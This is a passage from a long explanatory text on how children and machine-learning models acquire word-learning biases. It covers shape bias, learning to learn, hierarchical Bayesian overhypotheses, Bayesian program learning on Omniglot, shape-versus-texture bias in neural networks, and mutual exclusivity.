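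Smith and colleagues concluded that children may not need built-in constraints to solve Quine's "gavagai" problem. Yet some biases seem easier to teach than others. In a 2002 study, Larissa Samuelson tried to teach one group of young children a shape bias and another a material bias, but only the first group learned theirs. The second group may have needed more training, or something the children already knew may have made shape easier to learn. Smith and colleagues leave open whether children must already perceive shape as a separate property, or whether learning names helps them to do so.

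### Monkeys that learned to learn

The best-known early experiment on learning to learn used rhesus monkeys. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported giving them 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. On the first attempt at each problem, a monkey could only guess. On the second, it could in principle always choose correctly by staying with the object if it had found food and switching if it had not.

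*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys chose correctly on 52 per cent of second attempts in the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing. Over the last 112 problems, they were right more than 90 per cent of the time. They could not have worked out the answer to a new problem from the objects in earlier ones, so they must have learned something about the problems in general. Harlow described this as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

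Harlow contributed a way to measure learning to learn, but the idea was older. Thomas (2019), in *Learning to Learn*, traces versions of it to the 1890s and notes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the phrase "learns to learn" in 1942.

The monkeys may have learned something less abstract than a rule. On Medin's account, seeing an object makes a monkey expect food or no food. These expectations feel much the same across problems, even though the objects differ, so the monkey can learn to respond to them. Either way, training on more varied objects helped. In one study, monkeys that had spent 2,000 trials on only six pairs of objects later did about as well on new problems as monkeys with no such practice. In another, monkeys that saw only new pairs during training did better afterwards than monkeys that had mostly seen repeated ones.

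What an animal learns from experience also depends on what it can perceive. In the 1960s the psychologist J. M. Warren compared species on Harlow's task and found that a rhesus monkey reached 85 per cent correct on second attempts after 400 problems, while a rat reached 60 per cent after 1,800. Warren later rejected this as a comparison of learning ability, because primates see far better than most mammals. When Thomas and a colleague used smells instead of objects in a similar task, three rats averaged 87 per cent correct on second attempts within 30 problems. The rats could also learn to learn when the problems used a sense they were good at.

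### Learning what categories are like

A learner can get from a few examples to a general expectation about categories by forming what Goodman called an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. Suppose you empty several bags of marbles and find that some hold only black marbles and others only white. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you would probably expect the rest to be black too. One marble is little evidence by itself, but the earlier bags have led you to believe that each bag holds a single colour. The shape bias works in the same way, as a belief that objects with the same name have the same shape.

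Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, showed how a learner could acquire one. A hierarchical Bayesian model learns about individual categories and about what categories are like in general at the same time. Theirs has four parts, where the symbol ~ means "comes from this probability distribution":

$$\alpha \sim \text{Exponential}(\lambda) \qquad \beta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1)$$

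$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta) \qquad y_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_i)$$

The marbles drawn from bag i are yᵢ, and θᵢ is the true mix of colours in that bag. The Dirichlet distribution gives a probability to every possible mix. Its base, β, is the average mix across all the bags, and its concentration, α, controls how closely each bag resembles that average. When α is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour, and when it is large, all the bags have about the same mix. The number λ sets the average value of α in the model's prior, before any marbles are drawn, and Kemp and colleagues set λ to 1.

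Suppose there are two colours and both are equally common overall, so that β is 0.5 for black. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

$$P(\text{next black} \mid \text{one black}) = \frac{1 + \alpha \times 0.5}{1 + \alpha}$$

The formula works as if the learner had already drawn α imaginary marbles from the bag, half of them black, and then added the real one. If α is 0.1, the imaginary marbles count for little and the predicted probability of black is 1.05/1.1, or 0.95. If α is 10, they outweigh the real marble and the probability is 6/11, or 0.55. The smaller α is, the more the learner can infer about a bag from a single marble.

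The model learns α from the bags it has already seen. The same formula gives two marbles from one bag a probability of matching of about 0.95 if α is 0.1 and 0.55 if α is 10, so a matching pair is about 1.75 times as likely under the smaller value. Ten bags that each yield a matching pair favour the smaller value by 1.75¹⁰, or about 270 to 1. A pair that doesn't match cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were. The full model does this for every possible value of α instead of just two. After it has seen 20 bags, each all black or all white, and then one black marble from a new bag, it estimates the proportion of black marbles in the new bag at 0.99. If α and β are fixed at their starting averages, the estimate is 0.75, however many other bags the model has seen.

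People reason in a similar way. In 1983 Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked adults to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar island people, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the group had brown skin but estimated a much lower rate of obesity, often explaining that skin colour varies little within such a group and weight varies a lot. In the model, these beliefs correspond to a small α for skin colour and a large α for weight.

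The same arithmetic helps explain how a toddler could learn so much from eight toys. If there are ten equally common shapes, two toys with the same name rarely match by chance. Each matching pair is about five times as likely under an α of 0.1 as under an α of 10, and four matching pairs are about 650 times as likely. Given a description of the toys from Smith's experiment, the model preferred the object with the same shape for both trained and new names, as the children did.

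Kemp and colleagues also predicted that if a learner can see only 64 marbles, the best way to teach that bags are uniform is to show two marbles from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those two but little about bags in general. Drawing one from each of 64 bags reveals nothing about uniformity, because no two marbles come from the same bag. The prediction fits the finding that monkeys benefited from varied problems, though those experiments were not designed to test it.

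The model predicts that children who saw the toys without names should also have acquired a general shape bias, as long as they understood which toys belonged together, but these children did not acquire one. Names may have a special role that the model lacks, or the children may not have realised that "here is one, here is another" referred to two things of the same kind.

An extended version of the model learns that different kinds of category follow different rules. After two examples from each of four categories, two of solid objects and two of nonsolid substances, it sorted the categories into two groups without being told how many to look for. It then extended a new name by shape for a solid thing and by material for a nonsolid one.

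### What the model takes for granted

Kemp and colleagues build several assumptions into their model. They specify what counts as a bag and which marbles came from which bag. In the toddler version, the model also represents shape, colour and texture separately, and can recognise a shape it has never seen as a shape. The form of each distribution and the value of λ are fixed in advance. Changing λ makes little difference to the results, so the model needs only a very weak assumption about how uniform categories are, but it depends heavily on having the right features to describe the toys.

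| Level | With marbles | With words | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | the marbles drawn | toys that share a name | data |
| Category | this bag is all black | a zup has this shape | learned |
| Overhypothesis | each bag has one colour | things with the same name share a shape | learned |
| Starting assumptions | bags can be more or less uniform | names pick out categories, and shape is a property | given |

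Whether a bias is innate or learned therefore depends on the level at which a theorist stops explaining and takes something as given. The theorist can always add a level above and ask how the learner acquired λ. Kemp and colleagues suggest adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. Linguists who believe in innate grammar use the same structure, with principles common to all languages at the top and the grammar of a particular language below. This structure makes the dispute more precise but doesn't end it. Spelke puts fairly specific expectations about objects at the top, while Smith and colleagues would put much less there.

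The model also weakens a common argument for innateness, that abstract knowledge cannot have been learned if it appears very early. If you drew two marbles from each of 32 bags and got 22 mixed pairs, five white pairs and five black ones, you would know little about any particular bag but be fairly sure that bags in general are mixed. A learner can therefore become confident about a general rule before knowing much about individual cases. Kemp and colleagues propose that infants might learn in this way that objects hold together, have edges and keep their shape. That is only a possibility, since the model has not been tested on what a two-month-old sees. But if infants can learn this way, their early knowledge of objects would look much the same whether they inherited it or learned it quickly.

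### Evolution as an outer learning process

If each level of a model can come from learning at the level above, the top level may come from evolution. Over many generations, natural selection favoured brains that learned useful things quickly. This resembles meta-learning, with a lifetime as the inner process and evolution as the outer one. On this view, an innate bias is still a product of experience, but of the ancestors' experience rather than the learner's own. The analogy is limited because parents pass on genes that help to build a brain, not the connections their own brains formed through learning.

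Some researchers defend neural networks by arguing that it may be unfair to compare a network that starts from random weights with a person who has had both a childhood and millions of years of evolution. Lake and colleagues agree that people start with far more, and say this is their point. But they doubt that adjusting the weights of a fixed network could reproduce what evolution did, because evolution also changed the structure of the brain. In machine learning, researchers make most such changes by designing new architectures. Lake and colleagues' doubt is less persuasive now than it was in 2016, because large language models have since acquired in-context learning without any change of architecture.

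The experience that the outer process learns from also matters. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argued at an event that evolution prepared infants through the general problems of reasoning and learning that living things have always faced, which had very little to do with language (reported by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, November 2025). Language models instead start with text that adults have written. If Andreas is right, a network may need far more language than a child hears partly because its training has to replace evolution as well as childhood learning.

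## How can a concept be learned from one example?

Someone who sees one letter of an unfamiliar alphabet can usually recognise it in another person's handwriting, copy it with sensible strokes, and invent another letter in the same style. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used these abilities to test how much familiar parts, causal knowledge and learning to learn each contribute to fast learning.

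They first collected Omniglot, a data set of 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. The alphabets include Hebrew, Korean and scripts invented for television shows such as *Futurama*. People on Mechanical Turk copied the printed characters with a mouse or trackpad. The web page recorded the path they drew, so the data include the order and direction of the strokes.

A model gets 30 of the alphabets, with 964 characters, as background experience, and the tests use characters from the other 20. There are five tasks. In one-shot classification, the learner sees one image of a new character and finds the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, all drawn by someone else. In parsing, the learner divides a character into strokes. The other three tasks are to draw new examples of a character, invent a character that fits a given alphabet, and invent one with no alphabet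 to follow.

### A character as a drawing program

Lake and colleagues' model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program includes random steps, so each run gives a slightly different drawing. The plan for a character, such as the letter A, is its type, and each drawing of it, such as a handwritten A, is a token.

To generate a new type, the model first picks a number of strokes, where a stroke lasts from putting the pen down to lifting it. It then picks how many smaller movements each stroke contains. For each movement, it chooses one of 1,250 primitives, depending on the movement before. A primitive is a loose template that gives the likely size of a curve and the likely positions of the five points that define it, so the same primitive can produce rounder or flatter curves. Finally, the model chooses where each stroke starts,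 which can be a place of its own, the beginning of an earlier stroke, the end of one, or somewhere along one. A capital T could be a horizontal stroke plus a vertical one that starts halfway along it.

To produce a token, the model shifts the points slightly, as an unsteady hand would, moves and resizes the whole character, and lays ink along the path to make a black-and-white image. For a type ψ with M tokens θ and their images I, the joint probability is

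$$P(\psi, \theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(M)}, I^{(1)}, \dots, I^{(M)}) = P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)$$

P(ψ) is the prior, which is higher for characters that combine common strokes in common ways. P(θ | ψ) is the probability of a particular drawing given the plan, and it falls as the drawing strays from the plan. P(I | θ) measures how well the inked path matches the pixels.

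Lake and colleagues estimated the model's numbers from the background alphabets, mostly by counting. They cut the recorded pen paths at every pause, which gave about 55,000 movements, and grouped similar ones to get the primitives. They also counted how often one primitive follows another and where people start to draw, which is usually near the top left. The recordings don't label how strokes connect, so the researchers fitted drawing programs to 800 background images and used those to estimate how common each type of connection is. About half of strokes start along an earlier one, and a third start independently. Then they refitted the programs to other drawings of the same characters and measured how far the points moved. This gives the model an overhypothesis, like the belief that every bag of marbles holds a single colour. Before it is shown a new character, it has an estimate of how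 much two drawings of the same character differ.

### From an image to a program

In the tests the model gets only a finished image, and must work out a program that could have drawn it. It does this in four steps:

1. It thins every line to a width of one pixel and marks the places where lines end or fork.
2. It traces the lines with an imaginary pen until it has covered them all, and repeats this many times with different random choices to get up to 150 candidate drawings.
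3. It divides the strokes of each candidate into movements, matches these to primitives, and keeps the candidates that the prior favours.
4. It adjusts the curves to fit the original image, tries other stroke orders and directions, and keeps the best few programs, weighted by their probability.

At a fork, the imaginary pen prefers to go straight on. The probability of an action A is proportional to

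$$e^{-\lambda\,\theta_A}$$

where θ_A is the angle of the turn in degrees, and λ sets how strong the preference is. Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees and going back over a line as 90. If λ is 0.05, a turn of 28 degrees is about a quarter as likely as going straight on, and lifting the pen is about a tenth as likely.

To classify a test image, the model takes its five best programs for the known character and fits each one to the image. It can move the points but must keep the same plan. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the matching image got a log-probability of −646, while two other characters got much lower values of −1,276 and −1,794. The model also fits programs for the test image to the known character, because its search is approximate and using both directions gave better results.

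### How well it did

In one-shot classification, where guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time, people had an error rate of 4.5 per cent and BPL had 3.3 per cent. A convolutional network that had learned to name all 964 background characters had an error rate of 13.5 per cent, and a Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had 8.0 per cent. Forty people answered ten questions each, so the gap between people and BPL is about five mistakes in 400 answers. The people also answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The results support calling BPL and people comparable, but they don't show that BPL is better.

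For the other tasks, the researchers ran what they called visual Turing tests. Judges saw drawings by people next to drawings by the program and had to say which were the program's. A judge who can't tell is right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested versions of BPL with something removed:

| Task | Judges' accuracy with BPL | Judges' accuracy with a reduced version |
|---|---|---|
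| Draw new examples of a character | 52% | 65% if each character is one continuous curve; 80% if drawings vary three times too much |
| Draw a character, shown as a movie | 59% | 71% if stroke order and direction are random |
| Invent a character for an alphabet | 49% | 69% without learned preferences about strokes |
| Invent a character freely | 51% | 68% if each character is one continuous curve; 64% without learned preferences about strokes |

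Judges did slightly better than chance on the movies, so the model's guesses about how people move the pen were good but imperfect. The results for invented characters need more caution. People had only three seconds to draw each one, because complex characters would have revealed that a person drew them. When the researchers deliberately matched BPL's inventions to the wrong alphabets, the judges' accuracy was still 49 per cent. Some judges expected the computer to copy the alphabet's style too closely and others expected it to miss the style, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model captured style.

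### What the model starts with

BPL learns a lot from the background alphabets, but its designers gave it the framework:

| Part of the model | Built in | Learned from background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | characters consist of pen strokes, which consist of smaller movements | the primitives, their order, and how many a character has |
| Connections | the four ways in which a stroke can start | how common each way is |
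| Variation | each drawing is a noisy copy of a plan | how large the noise is |
| Ink | a pen path leaves a line on the page | the look of the line |

Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they built in the causal knowledge that someone draws each character, so the model doesn't have to learn it. They suggest that a learner might acquire this knowledge at a higher level of the model. The model leaves out things that people notice, such as symmetry, parallel lines, and the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional.

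With such a strong framework, the model needs little background experience. Most people know only one or two alphabets, so Lake and colleagues also trained BPL on two different sets of only five alphabets each. Its error rates were 4.3 and 4.0 per cent, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

### The networks catch up on one task

Neural-network researchers quickly took up Omniglot, and many used meta-learning. A prototypical network, for example, trains on thousands of episodes, each with its own characters. It learns to turn images into lists of numbers so that drawings of the same character are close together. It then gives a test image the label of the nearest example.

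By 2018 several such networks had reported errors between 2.5 and 6.2 per cent, apparently close to human performance, but most of these results came from an easier test, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) pointed out in *The Omniglot challenge*, a progress report three years after the data set's release. The 20 characters came from different alphabets, and telling a Greek letter from a Korean one is easier than telling two Korean letters apart. The networks also trained on more alphabets, and on rotated copies of each character that counted as new ones, for 4,800 characters in all.

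When Lake and colleagues tested a prototypical network on the original task, its error rate rose from 4.0 to 13.7 per cent. With five background alphabets, it averaged 30.1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for BPL. Another network, which compares two images by alternating between them, reached an error rate of 1.5 per cent on characters from the same alphabet, but only after training on rotated and distorted copies. So a network with no built-in knowledge of strokes can classify images more accurately than people if it has been trained on thousands of characters.

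The progress report also criticized classifiers for performing only one of the five tasks. Nobody had built a network that attempted all five. Networks that could draw tended to produce smudged strokes, or examples that varied too much or too little. Lake and colleagues doubted that these drawings would fool a judge, but nobody had tested this.

### Networks that draw with strokes

Hybrid models keep the drawing program and use neural networks to fill in the details. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) uses one network to predict where the next stroke starts from the drawing so far, another to trace the stroke, and a third to predict whether the character is finished. After each stroke, an ordinary graphics routine adds the ink. BPL's prior treats the strokes of a character as largely independent, so the characters it generates often lack the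 consistency of real ones. In the hybrid, each stroke can depend on everything already drawn.

Feinman and Lake compared the hybrid with a plain network that treats a character as one long series of pen movements. On characters from unfamiliar alphabets, the hybrid predicted the drawings slightly but reliably better, with an average loss of 19.51 against 19.66 (lower is better). On new characters from familiar alphabets, the plain network did better in two of three comparisons. The built-in structure therefore helped when the test was further from the training data, as an inductive bias should.

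That hybrid could only invent characters. Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, added a way to infer the strokes from an image, and the new model could do four of the five tasks. Its classification error rate was 5.7 per cent, worse than BPL's but better than that of any network with the same background training. It learned from the drawings how strokes tend to meet, instead of using a list of four connections. As a result, its strokes sometimes joined sloppily. Feinman and Lake thought many of its drawings could pass for human, but left the visual Turing tests for later.

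Other researchers studied networks that draw without built-in strokes. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) scored networks on whether a classifier could recognise their drawings and on how much the drawings varied, since a good artist needs both. Some settings came close to people on both scores. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) repeated the comparison with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and still found a gap between the models and people.

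### Current vision models

Recent studies have mostly tested general-purpose models that take images and text, and on tasks other than the original five. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two Omniglot characters and asked whether rotating one would give the other. Guessing would score 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 76 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 77 per cent, but GPT-5.2 scored 99.5 per cent when the images were photographs.

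Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar things and have a poor grasp of shape. The drop from photographs to characters fits this, but familiarity can't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.2 spotted 70 per cent of the true rotations among Omniglot characters and only 53 per cent among printed English letters, which it must have seen far more often. Both companies have since released newer models. Spotting a rotated copy is also a different skill from recognising a character in someone else's handwriting.

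Familiarity can also mislead models when a strong prior overrides the evidence. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) describes a test with handwritten characters that contain errors. Most models could not tell a malformed character from the nearest real one, and some silently replaced it with the real one. Halady, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?*, tested whether six specialised models could learn a new image-processing task from one worked example. They found systematic failures in tests on 12 tasks and 14 collections of images. Earlier tests had mostly used tasks and images like those in the training data, where a model didn't need to adapt.

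### Reading people's priors from their mistakes

BPL starts with the right kind of part, the pen stroke, but in most new problems people have to decide what the parts are. Do, Ahn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *From Priors to Predictions*, using 75 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. Across 13,606 human attempts, people who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong answer.

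Do and colleagues represented each possible prior as a graph. Each node is something the solver treats as a unit, such as a single tile, a connected patch of one colour, or all the tiles of that colour, and lines join units whose relation might matter. A graph neural network, which passes information only along these lines, learned each puzzle from its few examples. With one node per tile and lines between neighbouring tiles, it solved nine of the 75 puzzles, all with local rules such as shifting or expanding a shape.

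In one harder puzzle, the solver must turn every patch of fewer than three tiles green. The network solved it from four examples when each node represented a patch and was labelled with its colour and size. Without the sizes, it always failed, often in the same way as people. Some people had recoloured only the blue patches and others the blue and grey ones, as if only colour mattered, and the network made both mistakes.

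The researchers then automated the search for a graph that led the network to a particular person's answer. For a puzzle about rotating a pattern, a graph linking every tile to every other produced the correct answer, and a graph linking only neighbouring tiles produced a common mistake, mirroring the pattern. This shows that a certain prior is enough to produce an answer, but the search could adjust up to nine settings to fit each answer, and another prior might have fitted as well. In a puzzle about filling in an enclosed area, the same graph produced both the correct answer and a common mistake, so the prior alone did not explain the difference.

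### Parts or practice?

Reduced versions of BPL give some idea of what one-shot learning depends on. The model's classification error rate rose only from 3.3 to 3.5 per cent without its learned preferences for particular strokes, positions and connections. It rose to 14.0 per cent when the model treated each character as one continuous curve, and to 11.0 per cent when the model allowed too much variation between drawings of a character. Recognising characters therefore depended on representing them as strokes and on a fair estimate of how much handwriting varies, but hardly at all on information about which strokes are common. Inventing a convincing character and drawing one in a natural order depended much more on experience with other alphabets.

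BPL's results are evidence about a model, and people may learn differently. The comparison with neural networks may also overstate the value of BPL's built-in parts, since the networks started from random weights. Over decades of looking at objects and drawings, people may have learned some of what BPL's designers built in.

Practice seems to matter for people. In *The Unwritten Benchmark* (2026), people watched the motion of handwriting and tried to work out what it spelled. They did well with ordinary writing and less well with cursive, and several said the styles they used themselves were easier. This suggests they recognised letters partly by knowing how to write them, though a few comments are weak evidence.

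*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that networks can learn quickly and combine parts if their training data come from systems with rules and reusable parts, and that people also grow up surrounded by such systems, including writing. If so, the knowledge that characters are made of strokes could come from experience. The 2020 hybrid, which learned how strokes connect, is a small step towards showing this, but it learned from recordings of people drawing, and its designers still had to build that knowledge in.

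Lake and colleagues proposed giving the classification task to infants who can sort things by sight but don't yet scribble. If these infants already treat a new character as a set of strokes, they can't have learned to do so by writing.

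## Do neural networks develop children's word-learning biases on their own?

Most neural networks have neither built-in pen strokes nor practice at learning from one example. They train on a single large task, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word, which doesn't require them to be good at learning new words. A shape bias or mutual exclusivity could still appear as a by-product. Learning just four names gave the toddlers in Smith and colleagues' study a general shape bias. For networks, the answer has changed several times, partly because experiments differ in what they set shape against.

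### Shape against colour

In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave a version of the toddlers' test to Inception, a network trained to sort the ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They showed it a picture of an object and two comparison pictures, one of the same shape and one of the same colour. Each comparison picture had its own new name. The researchers compared the numbers that the network computes for each picture just before choosing a label, and gave the object the name of the comparison picture whose numbers were closer to its own.

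The network chose by shape 68 per cent of the time with photographs of toys from Linda Smith's laboratory, where chance is 50 per cent, and 97 per cent of the time with everyday objects on a white background. In one of the everyday-object problems, it had to match a silver tuning fork with either a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo.

Ritter and colleagues then trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. Over training, the average rate at which the copies chose by shape rose from 45 to 63 per cent on the toys and from 59 to 96 per cent on the everyday objects. The copies classified photographs almost equally well, but some had noticeably stronger shape biases than others, so we can infer little about a network's biases from its accuracy.

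ImageNet is a poor model of children's experience because it has over a million labelled photographs, while children typically show a shape bias before they know 100 object names. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, therefore asked how little training a network needs to develop this bias. Their first network received each object as 60 ones and zeros, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. Objects with the same name had the same shape pattern but varied in colour and texture. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units and learned to name the objects.

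To test the network, Feinman and Lake invented an object with a new shape, colour and texture, and three others that matched it in shape, colour or texture alone. They counted as the network's choice whichever of the three produced hidden-layer activity most similar to that of the first object. An untrained network chose the shape match 35 per cent of the time, close to the third expected by chance. After training on three examples of each of four categories, it did so 80 per cent of the time. Smith's toddlers had reached about 70 per cent after two examples of each of four categories, though they were also learning outside the laboratory.

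A likely explanation is that training strengthens the shape units' connections, because only those units help to predict the name, while a penalty on large weights shrinks the others. A new shape is encoded by the same 20 units, so it also has more influence than a new colour. But this works only because Feinman and Lake had already separated shape from colour and texture, much as Kemp's Bayesian model is given these features in advance.

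They next trained a small convolutional network on pictures of coloured polygons, from which it had to learn to detect shape. It needed more examples, reaching 75 per cent after six examples of each of eight categories. When the names followed colour instead, the network learned a colour bias from only three examples of each of two categories. Colour is easier for a network to detect because a single pixel is enough. The children in Samuelson's study, by contrast, picked up a shape bias but not a material bias. These networks learn whatever regularity the names follow, but the regularities they learn easily differ from those that children learn easily.

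### Cats with elephant skin

ImageNet-trained networks looked less human when shape conflicted with texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Ten people and four ImageNet-trained networks sorted the images into 16 familiar categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and GoogLeNet, a close relative of the network that Ritter and colleagues tested, did so 31.2 per cent of the time.

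The two findings are compatible. A network can group two tuning forks of different colours by recognising their prongs or the sheen of the metal, without representing the whole outline. The tasks also differed. Ritter and colleagues tested how a network extends a new name, while Geirhos and colleagues tested how it recognises categories from its training.

Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training photographs. Texture alone is often enough to identify an ImageNet picture: a network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the pictures. The researchers then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. The patch network's top-five accuracy on these images was only 10 per cent. When ResNet-50 was trained on them, it chose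 by shape 81 per cent of the time on the cat-and-elephant test. The same architecture can therefore acquire either preference, depending on the images it is trained on.

### What the conflict test measured

Later work has questioned the size and nature of this difference between people and networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the cat with elephant skin, which gives texture an unfair advantage. The human participants also answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have biased them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images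 did.

The score can also mislead because it is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network recognising 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one recognising 80 and 20 per cent. Convolutional networks identified the shape in only 4 per cent of the conflict images and the texture in only 21 per cent when they could answer with any ImageNet label.

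Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. Twenty people and a range of networks then identified the objects. The table gives the share of their original accuracy that each kept:

| | Pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
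|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling leaves most of the texture in place, so a network that relied on texture should have performed well, but the basic ResNet-50 did not. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The shuffled pieces also create false edges, which may reduce networks' accuracy more than people's, so some of the drop may be unrelated to shape. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a network that relies mostly on texture.

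Kim and colleagues built a new test in which shape and texture appear in separate images that people can easily recognise. On this test, ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the older test. Two newer families of models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. OpenCLIP learned from pictures with captions, but DINOv2 learned from pictures alone, so a network can come to prefer shape without any language.

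Language and the order of experience may still help. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), adding language to the training of image classifiers made them rely less on texture and more on shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) produced a similar shift by adapting the training images to the way an infant's sight develops. Both measured the change with conflict images, so the doubts about that test also apply to them.

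### New names for models that see and read

A model may recognise a cat by its outline without expecting a new word, such as "dax", to apply to objects of the same shape. Researchers can copy the children's experiments more closely with models that take both pictures and text, because they can tell these models an object's new name. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) did this with versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*. In one task, the model learned that a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and then had to name a yellow cube.

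The models went by shape moderately more often than by colour, and the preference was usually stronger with photographs than with written descriptions. It also depended partly on how the question was put, as the models were more likely to go by colour when a written description mentioned colour before shape. Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat whatever comes first as more important, as people often do in conversation. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) likewise found that instructions could shift such models towards shape or texture, though not completely.

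*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with people. The researchers gave invented names to 90 things, including ordinary objects, hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and objects unlike anything real. They then used image-editing software to change each one step by step. Thirty people and the models rated whether the altered object could still have the same name. Both accepted changes of texture more readily than changes of shape, but the models went on accepting altered objects that people rejected. The researchers checked 100 of the more complex edits and found that 18 were faulty.

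The same study contains a hint of mutual exclusivity. The researchers showed the models a picture with an invented name, such as a chair called "blomwich", and then asked for a caption for an altered version. All five models used the invented name least for familiar objects and most for completely new ones. Tür and colleagues compare this to children's reluctance to accept a second name. A simpler explanation is that chairs are so commonly captioned "chair" that one example with a different name has too little influence to change the caption. Markman and Wachtel also gave children a different task, which was to work out which of two objects a new word refers to. The models Tür and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also several generations old.

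### Why ordinary training works against mutual exclusivity

Gandhi and Lake (2019), in *Mutual exclusivity as a challenge for deep neural networks*, gave networks a very simple version of the test used with children. There were 100 words and 100 objects, and each word named exactly one object. Given a word, a network assigned each object a probability of being its meaning. It trained on 90 of the pairs and then received one of the ten remaining words. It could not know which object that word named, but if it had learned the one-to-one pattern, it would expect one of the ten objects without a name. The score is the total probability the network gives to those ten objects, so a perfect learner scores 1 and one that guesses evenly among all the objects scores 0.1.

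None of the more than 400 networks trained, which varied in design and settings, came close to a score of 1, which would mean putting all the probability on objects without names. Almost all ended training with a lower score than they started with, putting nearly all the probability on objects that already had names. Training on thousands of word-object pairs did not help either.

The arithmetic of training explains why. The network computes a score z for each object and turns the scores into probabilities. Training then reduces the loss, which is −log P(c), where c is the correct object:

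$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log P(c))}{\partial z_j} = P(j) \quad \text{for every } j \neq c$$

The second formula is positive, so reducing the loss means lowering the score of every wrong object. A named object's score falls a little each time another word comes up and recovers when its own word does. The ten nameless objects are always wrong answers, so their scores only go down. The same weights produce the scores for every word, so the nameless objects' scores stay low when a new word arrives. Most classifiers and language models are trained with this kind of loss.

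One modification rewarded the network for spreading its guesses, which kept the score at the level of an untrained network by making the network less sure of the words it had learned. Researchers can also build in the assumption of mutual exclusivity. *Deep daxes* (2020) reports that mutual exclusivity can arise in networks from biases in how they learn, together with strategies for working out what a speaker means. A network can also learn it by practising on many small problems that require it.

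Whether a network should have this bias depends on its task. Gandhi and Lake looked at English sentences paired with their German translations, in random order. When an English sentence contained a new word, its translation did too more than 90 per cent of the time for about the first 4,000 pairs, and more than half the time for about the first 37,000. Much of this is because nearly every word is new at the beginning, but a new English word always raised the chance of a new German one. They also looked at ImageNet pictures, ordered so that some categories were much rarer than others. At least one picture in 20 belonged to a new category until about 112,000 pictures had been shown, but a classifier learning from them gave new categories less than a 1 in 20 chance after about 9,000. Its expectations therefore fit a world where everything already has a name, unlike the world children live in.

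### Children and a network with the same few labels

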